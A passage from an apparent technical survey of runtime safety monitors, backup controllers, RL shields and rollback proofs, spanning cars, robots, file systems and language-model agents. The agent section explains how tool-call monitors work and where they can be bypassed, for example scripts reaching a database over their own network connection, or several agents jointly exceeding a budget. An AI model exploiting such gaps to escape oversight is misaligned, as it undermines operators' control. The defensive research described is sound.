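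A preprint, *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026), compares the three methods. It proves that gatekeeper does not override the main controller in any state where model predictive shielding does not, because the switching times gatekeeper can test include one period. The result for backup control barrier functions is slightly weaker. If the backup control barrier function filter makes no correction in a recoverable state or in any recoverable state nearby, the main controller can run for some short time without leaving the recoverable set, and gatekeeper will accept that switching time. This argument fails at the edge of the region where the filter makes no correction.

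Kim and colleagues then simulated a robot in a narrow hallway. An obstacle as wide as the hallway sweeps through at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed, and starts again from the left each time it reaches the far end. The only shelter is a pocket in the side wall, and the backup controller drives the robot there. The main controller's commands went through unchanged on 28.8% of steps with backup control barrier functions, 55.3% with model predictive shielding and 87.5% with gatekeeper. The first two methods kept the robot safe but sent it back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, so it never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, the robot waited in the pocket during the obstacle's first pass, then set off and reached the goal.

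In a second simulation, of a motorway, all three methods reached the goal, and the main controller ran without intervention on 60.8%, 67.5% and 100% of steps. Each figure is an average of only five trials. Panagou, who helped develop gatekeeper, is also an author of the comparison. The proofs support the general ranking, but the size of the gap surely depends on the scenario, and the hallway scenario favours a method that can plan to reach shelter later.

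Computing time needn't be an obstacle. In the hallway, where the period was 100 milliseconds, gatekeeper took an average of 10.86 milliseconds per step when it tried the switching times one after another and 1.30 milliseconds when it tried them in parallel. But if the search covers too short a time or too few switching times, gatekeeper behaves much like model predictive shielding.

Gatekeeper may also take longer to stop the robot, which the percentages don't show. In the hallway, it could commit to up to ten seconds of the main controller followed by twelve of the backup controller, so the deadline k in the reach-avoid requirement is 22 seconds, compared with about twelve for model predictive shielding. An operator who wants to be able to stop the robot at short notice may prefer model predictive shielding, even though it is more conservative.

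### Making the main controller supply the evidence

All these monitors need the system's state as input, including the distance to the nearest obstacle. In a self-driving car, that information comes from perception software, which is usually more complicated than the controller and often contains large neural networks. A plain Simplex monitor relies on this software, so the software is part of the trusted base.

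Giving the monitor simple perception of its own doesn't solve the problem. Jackson and colleagues argue that no conventional monitor for a self-driving car can be simple enough to verify while also preventing collisions in a wide range of conditions and not intervening without good reason. For example, a monitor might brake when the share of its laser scanner's readings that are close to the car passes a threshold. A threshold low enough to detect a motorcycle would also make the monitor brake for falling snow. Telling the two apart requires the kind of complex software that the monitor was supposed to do without.

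In Certified Control, the main controller has to send a certificate with each proposed action. The certificate contains the action, a selection of sensor readings cryptographically signed by the sensor, and sometimes an interpretation of those readings. The controller can choose which readings to include but can't fabricate any. If the certificate fails the monitor's check, the monitor blocks the action or substitutes a safer one.

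For "continue straight ahead", the readings come from a LiDAR unit, a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses. A reading at 40 m is evidence that nothing blocks that particular line for 40 m. The main controller removes the readings that it takes for snowflakes and sends the rest. The monitor then checks that

1. no reading in the certificate is closer than the car's stopping distance;
2. the readings extend across the whole lane, from side to side and from top to bottom;
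3. the gaps between neighbouring readings are no larger than a set limit.

An obstacle wider and taller than the permitted gaps must block at least one of the lines, and the reading along that line would have been too close. Jackson and colleagues checked this geometric argument with Z3 for rows of up to 100 readings and proved by hand that the monitor's code carries out the checks correctly. The monitor has 32 lines of code, while the software that produces the certificate has 2,162, even though it contains no machine learning.

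They tested it on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti as snow. The main controller removed the confetti from the readings, and the monitor accepted the certificate. They then changed the main controller so that it also discarded readings of some plastic cables, which represented fallen branches. The monitor rejected the resulting certificate because its gaps were too large. A mistake in the snow filter can therefore stop the car unnecessarily, but it can't hide an obstacle larger than the permitted gaps.

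The natural substitute for driving ahead is braking, and the last accepted certificate is evidence that the car has room to brake. This holds only if the checked distance includes the distance the car travels before the next check, which makes the total 28.4 m rather than 26.25 m in the earlier example. The certificate also does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the lane after the scan.

The size of obstacle that a certificate can rule out depends on the gaps permitted between readings. In an earlier version of *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, one setting rules out obstacles at least 3.5 cm wide at a distance of 3.7 m, but only those at least 90 cm wide at 96 m, the stopping distance at 70 miles per hour. At that range, the certificate can rule out a car but not a motorcycle. A tall thin pole or a parking barrier can also fit between the readings, and the monitor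 can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock. The average certificate took up about 3 kilobytes, and the monitor checked it in tens of milliseconds.

The experiments didn't include the signatures, without which a faulty or malicious main controller could make up readings. In a timing test, signing and verifying 100 readings took 1.4 milliseconds when the scanner and the monitor shared a secret, but about half a second with RSA, a standard public-key method. A signature shows only where a reading came from, so someone who deceives the sensor itself will get a signed false reading. A later section on adversaries discusses this problem.

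Camera perception is harder to certify than LiDAR. Chow and colleagues also built a certificate for the position of lane markings. The monitor checks that the two lines are parallel, the right distance apart, and visible in the image. It caught several real errors by the driver-assistance system openpilot, but it also rejected correct lines where the paint had faded. Checking took about 0.18 s on a laptop, which is too slow for the 0.1 s period in the earlier example. Chow and colleagues regard this certificate as inherently less trustworthy than the LiDAR one, because lane markings are a social convention, whereas a laser reading is physical evidence of empty space.

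### From the proof to the running program

A safety proof about a model does not apply to a machine that behaves differently from the model. ModelPlex, which Mitsch and Platzer introduced in 2014, takes a model already proved safe and derives a formula that a monitor can evaluate as the machine runs. The formula relates two successive measurements, and comes with a proof that if it is true, the model allows the step between them. As long as every step passes, the safety proof applies to the real machine.

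For the toy robot, the formula would require the new speed v′ to differ from the old speed v by at most one, and the free distance to shrink by v′. If the controller brakes at speed 3 on a wet patch, the robot is still moving at speed 3 a tick later. The monitor also receives the action the controller chose, so it can detect that the speed should have been 2 and that the model no longer describes the floor. By then the robot has already lost the room it needed. Unlike a check on the controller's decisions, which can block a bad command before it takes effect, a check on the physics can detect a departure only after it has happened, so the model has to include some margin for the first bad step.

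The formula must then become a program, and both rounding and the compiler can introduce errors. VeriPhy, by Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), covers every step from the formula to machine code. It starts from a ModelPlex monitor, replaces exact numbers with intervals certain to contain them, and compiles the result with CakeML, a compiler with its own correctness proof. The main controller is not verified, but a verified fallback replaces any of its decisions that fail the check. If the interval is too wide to settle a comparison, the program treats the check as failed, so rounding can cause an unnecessary stop but cannot let an unsafe decision pass.

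Even when the monitor switches in time, the backup controller can run too late. SOTER's compiler generates the switching code from a description of the two controllers, and developers have to show that the controllers meet its conditions. In long simulated flights, drones still crashed because the operating system didn't run the backup controller soon enough. SOTER's developers suggested using a real-time operating system, which guarantees that programs run on schedule. The scheduling delay is part of δ in the formula for stopping distance, so the operating system belongs to the trusted base unless another component guarantees the timing.

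### Fallbacks for the fallback

A backup controller also relies on assumptions, and a second backup controller with weaker assumptions can take over if the first one's fail. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) applies this to a car that has to cross several lanes of traffic and stop at a particular place on the hard shoulder. The first backup controller is guaranteed to get the car there without a collision if the other vehicles keep a constant speed. If one of them speeds up or slows down, the second takes over and follows the ordinary RSS rule for keeping a distance, which still prevents a collision but doesn't guarantee that the car will reach the hard shoulder.

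To prove this, they use statements of the form

A : [P] α [Q] : G.

If program α starts when P is true, and assumption A holds throughout, then α keeps G true while it runs and finishes with Q true. For the first backup controller, A means that the other vehicles keep their speed, Q means that the car has stopped at the chosen place, and G means that it hasn't hit anything. The logic also has a construction that runs α only while A holds, then starts another program.

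The rules of the logic combine the proofs for the two controllers into one for the layered system, with a strong guarantee if A holds throughout and a weak one if it doesn't. The switch might happen when another driver brakes while the car is halfway between two lanes, and the second controller can help only if its starting condition P is true there. The combined proof therefore has to show both that each controller is safe and that the first, while driving, keeps the second available.

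Backup controllers for different dangers can also conflict, such as when an aircraft has one that keeps it from hitting the ground and another that keeps it inside a permitted area. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, which may mean leaving the permitted area to avoid a hill. A single controller that accounts for both dangers might find a way to avoid both, but it takes more work to develop and verify. For a drone, staying inside the permitted area may be what the quarantine requires, so whoever certifies it needs to know which danger the system handles first.

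### Monitors for software agents

An agent built on a language model acts on the world through *tools*, such as a shell, a browser or a payment service. The obvious place for a monitor is between the agent and its tools, where it can check each request before a tool carries it out. The language model then serves as the unverified main controller.

AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), is a small language for writing the monitor's rules. Each rule specifies a triggering event, the conditions to check, and the response. For example, if the agent is about to run a command that deletes files outside its working folder, the monitor might ask the user first. It can also stop the agent, carry out a different action, or have the language model reconsider. Having the model reconsider is the weakest response because it relies on the component the monitor is meant to check. Wang and colleagues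 report that AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by code-writing agents and added only milliseconds of delay. However, a rule can only catch what its author thought of, and a certificate would also have to cover the remaining cases.

A software monitor has one advantage over a monitor in a car, because the agent has to wait while its request is checked and can't act between checks. This is true only if every action goes through the monitor, as James Anderson's 1972 report on computer security for the US Air Force required. The report also required the monitor to be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse.

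Many agents make the first requirement hard to meet. The request "run cleanup.py" doesn't show a monitor what the script will do, and the script might delete a database over its own network connection. Reading the script first isn't always enough, because no algorithm can predict what every program will do. It is better to run the agent and everything it starts in an isolated environment without credentials or a direct network connection. The script then has to go through the monitor to reach the database. The software that isolates the agent becomes part of the trusted base.

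Even a monitor that observes every action can't enforce every requirement. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider showed that a monitor which can only watch a program and stop it can enforce only *safety properties*, which say that some bad thing never happens. A run that violates such a property does so at a definite moment, so the monitor can stop the program just before. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker later showed that a monitor which can also withhold or insert actions can enforce more. The table applies these results to an agent that works with a company's records.

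| Requirement | Can a monitor between the agent and its tools enforce it? |
|---|---|
| The agent never deletes a table that has no current backup. | Yes, if the monitor can check the backup itself. |
| After reading a personnel file, the agent sends no email outside the company. | Yes, but it will also block harmless emails. |
| The agent's emails reveal nothing about the personnel files. | Not exactly, because this depends on what the agent would have written if the files had been different. |
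| The agent eventually finishes moving the records. | No, because at any moment it might still finish later. |
| Within ten minutes of a stop request, no operation is half finished. | Only if a backup controller can finish or undo the operation in time. |

The last requirement is the kind that matters for a fallback. Halting the agent at ten minutes doesn't meet it, because an operation may be half finished. As with a car, something has to take over earlier and do the remaining work.

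Several agents can also together break a rule that each of them obeys. Suppose a team has a budget of €1,000 and has spent €600. Two agents each ask to spend another €300. If the monitor checks both requests before either payment goes through, it approves both, and the total reaches €1,200. The monitor can avoid this by reserving the money when it approves the first request, but this requires a single record that all the agents share.

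Most rules of this kind are about permission. To protect a fallback, the monitor should check, as a car's monitor does, whether the backup controller will still work after the action. Permission doesn't imply reversibility, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recognises, and an agent might well have permission to delete the only copy of a table. The monitor could require the agent to name a backup with each deletion request, and confirm that the backup exists and matches the table. This is the same approach as Certified Control, with a backup in place of laser readings. The monitor could also limit the size of each transaction to keep the stopping time short.

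Blocking a request can also be unsafe. If an agent has withdrawn money from one account and the monitor blocks the deposit into another, the money is in neither account. The monitor has to evaluate both steps together before it allows the withdrawal, or the backup controller has to be able to put the money back.

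## Shielding a learned policy

The monitors in the previous section rely on one backup controller that engineers have chosen and verified. A *shield*, which a tool computes from a model of the system, instead permits every action that leaves some way to stay safe, even a way no engineer has thought of. Researchers study shields mainly for *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The program learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each state. Trial and error includes trying dangerous actions, so the shield has to work during training as well as afterwards.

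### A game on five cells

The computation treats safety as a game. In each round the system chooses an action, and the environment then chooses any outcome that the model allows, as if it were trying to cause an accident. The system loses if it ever enters a bad state. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the system can avoid losing forever, however the environment plays. To find it, the tool has to

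1. start with all the states that aren't bad;
2. remove every state in which each available action might lead outside the current set;
3. repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

For example, a robot moves along a corridor of five cells, where cell 5 is a drop. It can move left, stay, or move right. Moving right takes it one cell forward, but it may slip one cell further. Cell 4 slopes towards the drop, so a robot in cell 4 may slide into cell 5 whatever it does.

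The computation starts with cells 1 to 4. The first round removes cell 4, because every action there might lead to cell 5. The second round removes nothing, because the robot can stay where it is in each remaining cell. The winning region is therefore cells 1 to 3.

The shield permits exactly those actions that are sure to lead to a state in the winning region. It forbids moving right on cell 3, because that leads to cell 4 or 5. It also forbids moving right on cell 2, because a slip would take the robot to cell 4. On cell 1, moving right leads to cell 2 or 3, so the shield permits it.

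The winning region and the list of permitted actions are the certificate. As with other invariant sets, the checker only has to examine one step ahead. In this example, the seven permitted actions have eight possible outcomes, counting a move left from cell 1, where a wall keeps the robot in place. The checker must also confirm that every cell has at least one permitted action.

The shield can slow the robot down or keep it from its reward entirely. Suppose the robot starts on cell 1, earns its reward on cell 3, and slips on 10% of moves to the right. Without a shield, it keeps moving right. This takes 1.9 moves on average, but 9% of the time the robot ends up on cell 4 instead. With the shield, it can reach cell 3 only by slipping from cell 1. Whenever it lands on cell 2, it has to go back and try again, so it needs 19 moves on average. If the model allows for slipping but the real floor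 isn't slippery, the shielded robot never reaches cell 3.

### From traffic lights to water tanks

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for hardware designs that are too complex to verify. One of its examples is a traffic-light controller for a crossing between a highway and a farm road. The shield enforces three rules:

- The two roads never have a green light at the same time.
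- Both lights are red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
- The green light never passes from one road to the other without a moment when both are red.

A circuit that always showed red would obey all three, so Bloem and colleagues also require the shield to change the controller's output as little as possible. The shield can't halt the controller or wait for later events before acting, because the lights need a signal at every tick.

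Each correction makes the shield's next decision harder. Suppose the farm road has a green light and the controller turns both lights green. The shield can turn both red, but a working controller might have done that or kept only the farm road green, and the two cases allow different next steps. The shield therefore tracks both until a later output shows which case applies. Bloem and colleagues planted two bugs in a controller, and the shield corrected each one by changing the output for a single tick.

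Tracking all these possibilities takes a lot of computation, and in the worst case the time to build the shield grows exponentially with the number of states needed to encode the rules. Bloem and colleagues measured this on rules for a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which component may use a shared connection. It took 0.1 s to build the shield for rules with 3 states, 65 s for 15 states and 242 s for 18 states. For three of the nine sets of rules, the build hadn't finished after an hour. The number of states alone is a poor guide to the time. One set with 12 states and three outputs took 0.1 s, while another with 12 states and seven outputs was among the three unfinished builds.

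*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied shields to learning. In its running example, a program learns to operate the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank so that the heater uses as little energy as possible. Water flows out at up to 1 litre per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

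The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres and the highest safe level is 99. The tank could lose 3 litres once the valve closes, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. The game used to compute this shield has 602 states, which record the water level and how long the valve has been in its present position. The game leaves out the heater's energy use. A shield can therefore stay small even if the learning problem is very hard, as long as few of the problem's details matter for safety.

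Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield enforces the rules and forbids an action only if the environment in the model could then force a violation. Both results depend on the model. If the tank does something the model rules out, such as gaining 3 litres in one second, the game counts as won and the shield has no further obligations. This convention makes sense for computing the shield, but in a real plant such an observation should probably trigger the backup controller.

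Solving the game takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions, so a shield for a machine with many state variables has the same scaling problem as any other precomputed set.

### Before or after the choice

A *preemptive* shield gives the learning program a list of permitted actions to choose from, so it needs a learning algorithm that accepts such a list. A *post-posed* shield lets the program choose any action and replaces forbidden choices with permitted ones. It works with any policy, including one that is already trained. If the policy ranks several actions, the shield takes the highest-ranked one that it permits.

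When a post-posed shield replaces an action during training, the developers have to decide what the policy should learn from it. Suppose the robot in the corridor chooses to move right on cell 2 and the shield makes it stay. The training procedure can punish the choice or give it the reward that staying earned. With the second option, the policy may well learn to choose "right" on cell 2, because under the shield this has the same effect as staying. If the shield were later removed, the robot would move towards the drop. Punishing the choice makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield in place after training with either option, and the certificate doesn't cover the policy without it.

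Shields have had few applications in practice. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to a lack of convenient software and to the work of writing the model. Their library, TempestPy, connects shields to the standard tools for reinforcement learning, but in general somebody still has to write the model. The user also supplies a function that translates the program's observations into states of the model. That function belongs to the trusted base. If it reports cell 2 as cell 1, the shield will permit a move to the right. (A later section deals with observations that an adversary has falsified.)

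### Allowing a small risk

The shields described so far treat an unlikely accident the same as a certain one. Suppose a robot on cell 4 can get back to cell 3 by moving left, but slides into the drop 20% of the time when it tries. Moving right on cell 2 then carries a 2% risk of a fall, which is the 10% chance of slipping times the 20% chance of sliding afterwards. An operator might accept that risk to reach cell 3 in two moves instead of 19.

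TempestPy uses thresholds of this kind. For each action, it calculates the probability of an accident if the system takes that action and behaves as safely as possible from then on. The shield permits the action if this probability is within the threshold. If no action qualifies, it permits the least dangerous ones.

But small risks add up. With a threshold of 5%, the robot may move right on cell 2 any number of times, because each move carries a risk of only 2%. Over 50 such moves, the chance of at least one fall is about 64%.

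The preprint *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in *δ-shields*, an earlier design. A δ-shield blocks an action if it would raise the probability of an accident by more than a set factor. Because the shield checks each action separately, two permitted actions can together raise the probability by more than that factor, and the shield guarantees no limit on the probability of an accident over a whole run.

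Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can both always keep the total risk within a limit and never interfere with a policy that respects that limit. In essence, their counterexample places a robot in the left or the right room with equal probability. In each room, one action is harmless and the other always causes an accident. The limit on the probability of an accident is 50%, so a policy that takes the dangerous action in only one of the rooms respects it. A shield that never interferes with such policies has to permit the dangerous action in each room, so it also permits a policy that takes it in both rooms and always has an accident.

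The shield has information only about the room the robot is in, so its designers must make an assumption about the other room. *Pessimistic* shields assume the worst and would block the reckless action in both rooms. They guarantee the limit, but in the experiments of Heck and colleagues they permitted no more than classical shields did. *Optimistic* shields assume the safest behaviour elsewhere. They blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, and their guarantee is weaker.

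A *saturated* shield might permit the reckless action in the left room only. It guarantees the limit, and permitting anything more would break it. No algorithm computes such a shield directly, but Heck and colleagues approach one using a log of situations and the actions the policy chose in them. The shield is safe at every stage and becomes more permissive as the log grows, but the log may have to be very large.

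Another way around the problem is to make the policy commit itself in advance. In the preprint *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), each run starts with a *violation budget* equal to the permitted probability of an accident. With each action, the policy assigns a budget to every possible outcome, and the probability-weighted average of these budgets can't exceed the current one. In the two-room example, the policy could assign 100% to the left room and 0% to the right, which would let it be reckless only on the left. In the corridor, a budget of 5% is enough for two moves to the right on cell 2, but not for a third.

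Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that their shield admits every safe policy and no unsafe one. This is compatible with Heck and colleagues' proof that a seemingly similar shield is impossible, because in Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' setting a policy must divide its budget before the room is chosen at random. That division gives the shield the information it would otherwise lack.

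The certificate for such a shield assigns each state a number instead of merely placing it inside or outside a set. The number is an upper bound on the probability of an accident if the system behaves as safely as possible from that state. In the corridor, the numbers for cells 1 to 5 are 0, 0, 0, 0.2 and 1. The checker confirms that

1. every bad state has the number 1;
2. the number of the starting state is no higher than the permitted probability;
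3. every other state has an action for which the average number of the next state is no higher than its own.

On cell 4, moving left gives an average of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, so the condition holds. The check is still local, even though the property is now about probabilities.

### Probabilities and safe sets from data

Someone has to estimate the robot's slip rate, which is 10% here. Even a robot that slips on 3% of its moves has about a 1 in 20 chance of moving right 100 times without slipping. The obvious estimate from such a run is zero, and a shield based on it would permit moving right on cell 2 indefinitely.

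Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use a range for each unknown probability, wide enough to contain the true value with a chosen confidence. Their shield must keep to the limit even with the worst value in every range. In their experiments, shields based on single estimates could break the limit, while theirs kept to it and let the policy earn more reward as the number of samples grew. A certificate of this kind contains two probabilities, such as 99% confidence that the risk of an accident is at most 1%. Operating the robot more carefully lowers the risk but doesn't raise the confidence, which depends on the data.

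The preprint *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) estimates the safe set itself from data, for systems whose states can vary continuously. From every state in the set, some policy must keep the system inside it for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. If the system is still inside after N steps, the same guarantee applies to the next N, but the guaranteed probability of staying inside throughout falls with each period. With ε = 1%, it is about 37% over 100 periods.

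The method assumes that the transition probabilities depend linearly on known features of the state and action. Its theorem applies to a set chosen beforehand and uses independent data for each of the N steps of the calculation. In practice, the program searches for the set and updates it with the same data. This is risky because the search tends to select sets that look safe in the data, and some of them may look safe only by luck. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as a practical template unless someone supplies a further argument for its safety. Testing the final set on fresh data could provide that argument, but would have to be repeated after every update.

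### What the robot can't see

Suppose the robot starts on cell 1 but can't sense which cell it is on. After one move to the right, it may be on cell 2 or 3. The shield must permit only actions that are safe on both cells, so the robot can't move right again. After one move to the left, it may be on cell 1 or 2. It is certain to be on cell 1 only after a second move to the left.

Each state of the game is now a set of cells where the robot might be. A grid of n cells has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 64 cells. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) note in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* that the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can avoid exponential time in the worst case.

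Carr and colleagues reduce the work by dividing the model into parts, computing a shield for each part, and passing on the robot's possible positions when it crosses from one part to another. With four parts of 16 cells, each part has 65,535 sets of possible positions, although it also has to include the cells just beyond its border. They report that their method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier model-based methods could. The method requires a list of possible transitions, but not their probabilities.

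### Several robots at one door

Two robots approach a doorway from opposite sides, and only one fits through at a time. Each can go or wait, and the only unsafe combination is for both to go. A central shield can permit the other three combinations. But if each robot has its own shield and can't rely on the other robot to wait, both shields have to forbid going, and both robots wait forever.

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) solve this with contracts in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a paper accepted to the European Conference on Multi-Agent Systems. If one robot's shield guarantees that its robot will wait, the other robot's shield can let its own robot go. The danger is circular reasoning, in which each guarantee holds only because the other does. An earlier method puts the robots in a fixed order, so that each relies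 only on guarantees from robots before it. Adalat and colleagues instead verify all the guarantees together, so robots can rely on one another without making the proof unsound. The learning program then tries several verified contracts and selects the one that earns the team the most reward.

Contracts of this kind can conflict with a fallback. Suppose one robot's shield guarantees that the robot will clear the doorway within three ticks, and the other robot times its approach accordingly. If an operator stops the first robot in the doorway, the guarantee fails and the second robot may drive into it. Either the contract has to allow for a stop at any moment, or stopping one robot has to stop the other in time.

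### Including the stop in the game

A shield can keep a system safe forever and still let it reach a state where it can't be safely stopped. Suppose the robot in the corridor balances on two wheels and falls over if someone switches it off anywhere except in a dock on cell 1. Suppose also that it can go down a step from cell 2 to cell 3 but can't climb back up. The winning region is still cells 1 to 3, because the robot can balance on cell 3 indefinitely. The shield therefore lets the robot move right from cell 1. If the robot slips and lands on cell 3, it remains safe according to the model, but nobody can safely switch it off again.

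To prevent this, the tool can first compute the recoverable set by working backwards from the dock, as in an earlier section. Cell 1 has rank 0 and cell 2 has rank 1. Cell 3 has no rank, because no action there leads back to the dock. The shield must then treat cell 3 as bad and can no longer permit moving right on cell 1, since the robot might slip. As a result, a robot that starts in the dock never leaves it. Replacing the step with a ramp would help this robot more than any improvement to the shield.

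The shields of Carr and colleagues can include a target as well as states to avoid. They point out that these shields keep the system out of dead ends but can't force it to visit the target. This is acceptable for a fallback, because the backup controller can take the system to the target once someone triggers the stop. But their objective only requires a way to reach the target with probability one, with no deadline. In the original corridor, the shielded robot is also certain to reach cell 3 eventually, but in about one run in 200 it still hasn't arrived after 99 moves.

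The deadline can be part of the game if the environment can press a stop button as one of its moves and the system must be safely stopped within k steps of a press. The deadline makes this requirement an ordinary safety rule. Bloem and colleagues used time limits in the same way to turn rules containing "eventually" into safety rules. Because the environment may press the button at any time, the winning region contains only states from which the system can still stop by the deadline. After a press, the shield permits only actions that let the system meet the deadline, so it can also serve as the backup controller.

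Rollback needs a similar addition. A shield whose only rule is against sending customer records outside the company will still let the agent delete its last snapshot. The model has to record whether an intact snapshot exists, and the game has to count every state without one as bad.

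## Proving that a rollback is safe

A shield can ensure that an intact snapshot always exists, but restoring the snapshot doesn't undo what the agent has done to the outside world. An agent restored to the moment before it paid an invoice may well pay it again.

A proof that a rollback is safe has to treat internal state and external effects separately. *Internal state* is what the system itself stores, such as files, settings and memory, and a saved copy can restore it exactly. *External effects* are changes to anything else, such as a payment, a sent email or a robot's position. Restoring a copy does not undo them, so the best available remedy is *compensation*, a later action meant to offset the effect.

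### Four kinds of action

In the preprint *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sort an agent's actions into four classes.

| Class | Example | What a rollback has to do |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading a file | Nothing |
| Exactly undoable | Creating a file | Delete the file |
| Compensable | Booking a ticket | Cancel it and pay the fee |
| Irreversible | Deleting the only copy of some data | Nothing would help |

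They call the first class "idempotent", which is slightly misleading because setting a flag is also idempotent but does change something. They also point out that once an agent has carried out an action of the third or fourth class, no amount of planning can avoid the resulting loss. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and it means that making an agent easier to roll back requires changing its tools, for example by adding a cancel function.

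Their *reversibility ratio* is the share of an agent's tools that belong to the first two classes. This is a crude measure. An agent with 19 harmless tools and one that deletes databases scores 95%, even if it constantly uses the one that deletes databases.

An action's class also depends on the circumstances. Deleting a file can be undone if a backup exists and is irreversible if none does. A hotel might let a guest cancel a booking free of charge until Friday evening, for a fee until Saturday, and not at all after that. The model used for a certificate therefore has to record whatever determines the class, including the time, rather than just attach a fixed label to each tool.

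The preprint *POLAR*, by Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), describes a gate that checks whether an agent's change can be undone before allowing it. For each tool, a person records whether another tool reverses it exactly, reverses it only under a stated condition, or compensates for it at a loss. The gate then looks for a sequence of calls that would undo the change, scores the sequence by its weakest step, and blocks the change if the score is below 0.8. For example, if the only way to undo a booking is a cancellation with a loss of 0.3, the score is at most 0.7 and the gate blocks the booking.

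Kang and colleagues call the undo sequence a hypothesis, not a proof that recovery will succeed. The gate checks conditions in the current state without fully simulating the state after the call. Its correctness also depends on the handwritten table. They tested the gate on simulated customer service tasks with six models in three domains, and the average reward rose in 8 of the 18 model-domain combinations. Most of the gains came from smaller models handling airline bookings, while stronger models often did worse with the gate. The reward measures whether the agent completed its task, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gate prevented any harm.

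### Sagas

A task usually consists of several actions, and a rollback has to deal with all of them. Garcia-Molina and Salem described the standard method for databases in *Sagas* (1987). A *saga* divides a long task into steps T₁, …, Tₙ and gives each step except the last a compensating step, C₁, …, Cₙ₋₁. The system guarantees that it will either complete all the steps or carry out

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁

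for some j, compensating for the latest step first.

The order matters. Suppose an agent creates a folder and then moves a customer's only contract into it. To undo this, it has to move the contract out before it deletes the folder. (The pseudocode of Zhai and colleagues works from the earliest action to the latest, which here would delete the contract.)

Others can see a saga's intermediate states and act on them. If an agent reserves a meeting room, fails to book a speaker and releases the room an hour later, somebody else may have moved their meeting in the meantime. The compensation restores the reservation list, but it doesn't move that meeting back.

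For the earlier certificate, the rank is the number of completed steps that still need compensation. Each compensating step lowers the rank by one if it succeeds, but it often has to happen before a deadline. Suppose the room is free to cancel until 18:00, and the agent must first cancel the catering, which takes up to ten minutes. The rollback then has to begin by 17:50. A certificate that lists the compensating steps without their time limits would still be accepted at 17:55, when it is too late to start the rollback.

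Irreversible steps are safest near the end. A plan can start with steps that can be compensated for, then take one irreversible step, and finish with steps that will eventually succeed if retried. If the irreversible step fails, the system compensates for the earlier ones, and if it succeeds, the system finishes the task. With two irreversible steps that can each fail, the first may succeed and the second fail, leaving the system unable to go back or be sure of finishing. A checker can test this ordering in a single pass through the plan.

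Someone also has to supply the compensating steps. In SagaLLM, a system described by Kang and colleagues, a language model generates them when it constructs the workflow. This saves work, but an unchecked compensating step is weak evidence that a rollback is available.

### Crashes during recovery

Even restoring internal state can fail, because a computer can lose power while saving or restoring a snapshot. Disks also buffer recent writes and may carry them out in any order until a program flushes the buffer. If 20 blocks are waiting to be written, a crash can leave any of 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of old and new blocks.

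File systems solve this with a *write-ahead log*. To change several blocks together, the file system has to

1. write all the new values to the log and flush the buffer;
2. write a mark that the log is complete, and flush again;
3. copy the values from the log to their proper places, and flush again;
4. erase the mark.

If the mark never reached the disk, the recovery program ignores the log, and the old values remain. If the mark is there, the program copies the new values from the log again. Copying them twice does no harm, so if the program crashes during recovery, it can start over.

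*Using Crash Hoare Logic for Certifying the FSCQ File System* (Chen, Ziegler and colleagues, 2015) gives a machine-checked proof that a complete file system, FSCQ, recovers correctly after a crash. Hoare logic describes code by a condition that holds before it runs and another that holds afterwards. Crash Hoare logic adds a *crash condition*, which covers every state a crash might leave the disk in.

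The proof must then show two more things. From every state that satisfies the crash condition, recovery must produce either the state before the operation or the state after it. If recovery itself crashes, it must leave the disk in a state from which recovery can start again. This second property makes the set of recoverable disk states invariant under crashes, so the disk stays recoverable however often the power fails. It doesn't guarantee that recovery finishes by any deadline, because if recovery needs twelve uninterrupted seconds and the power fails every ten, it never finishes.

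Later work extended the method. Yggdrasil (2016) used the solver Z3 to verify simpler file systems without handwritten proofs, DFSCQ (2017) covered file systems that postpone writes to save time, and DaisyNFS (2022) covered operations that run at the same time. Postponed writes matter for agents because a crash can erase the record of an action that has already happened. For example, an agent may pay an invoice and note "invoice paid", but lose the note if the machine crashes before writing it to disk.

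FSCQ also shows the limits of the trusted base. In 2018, Mohan and colleagues tested file systems by simulating crashes and found that FSCQ could lose data that a program had explicitly asked it to save, because of a mistake in code that the proof didn't cover.

### Restarting a controller before the plant becomes unsafe

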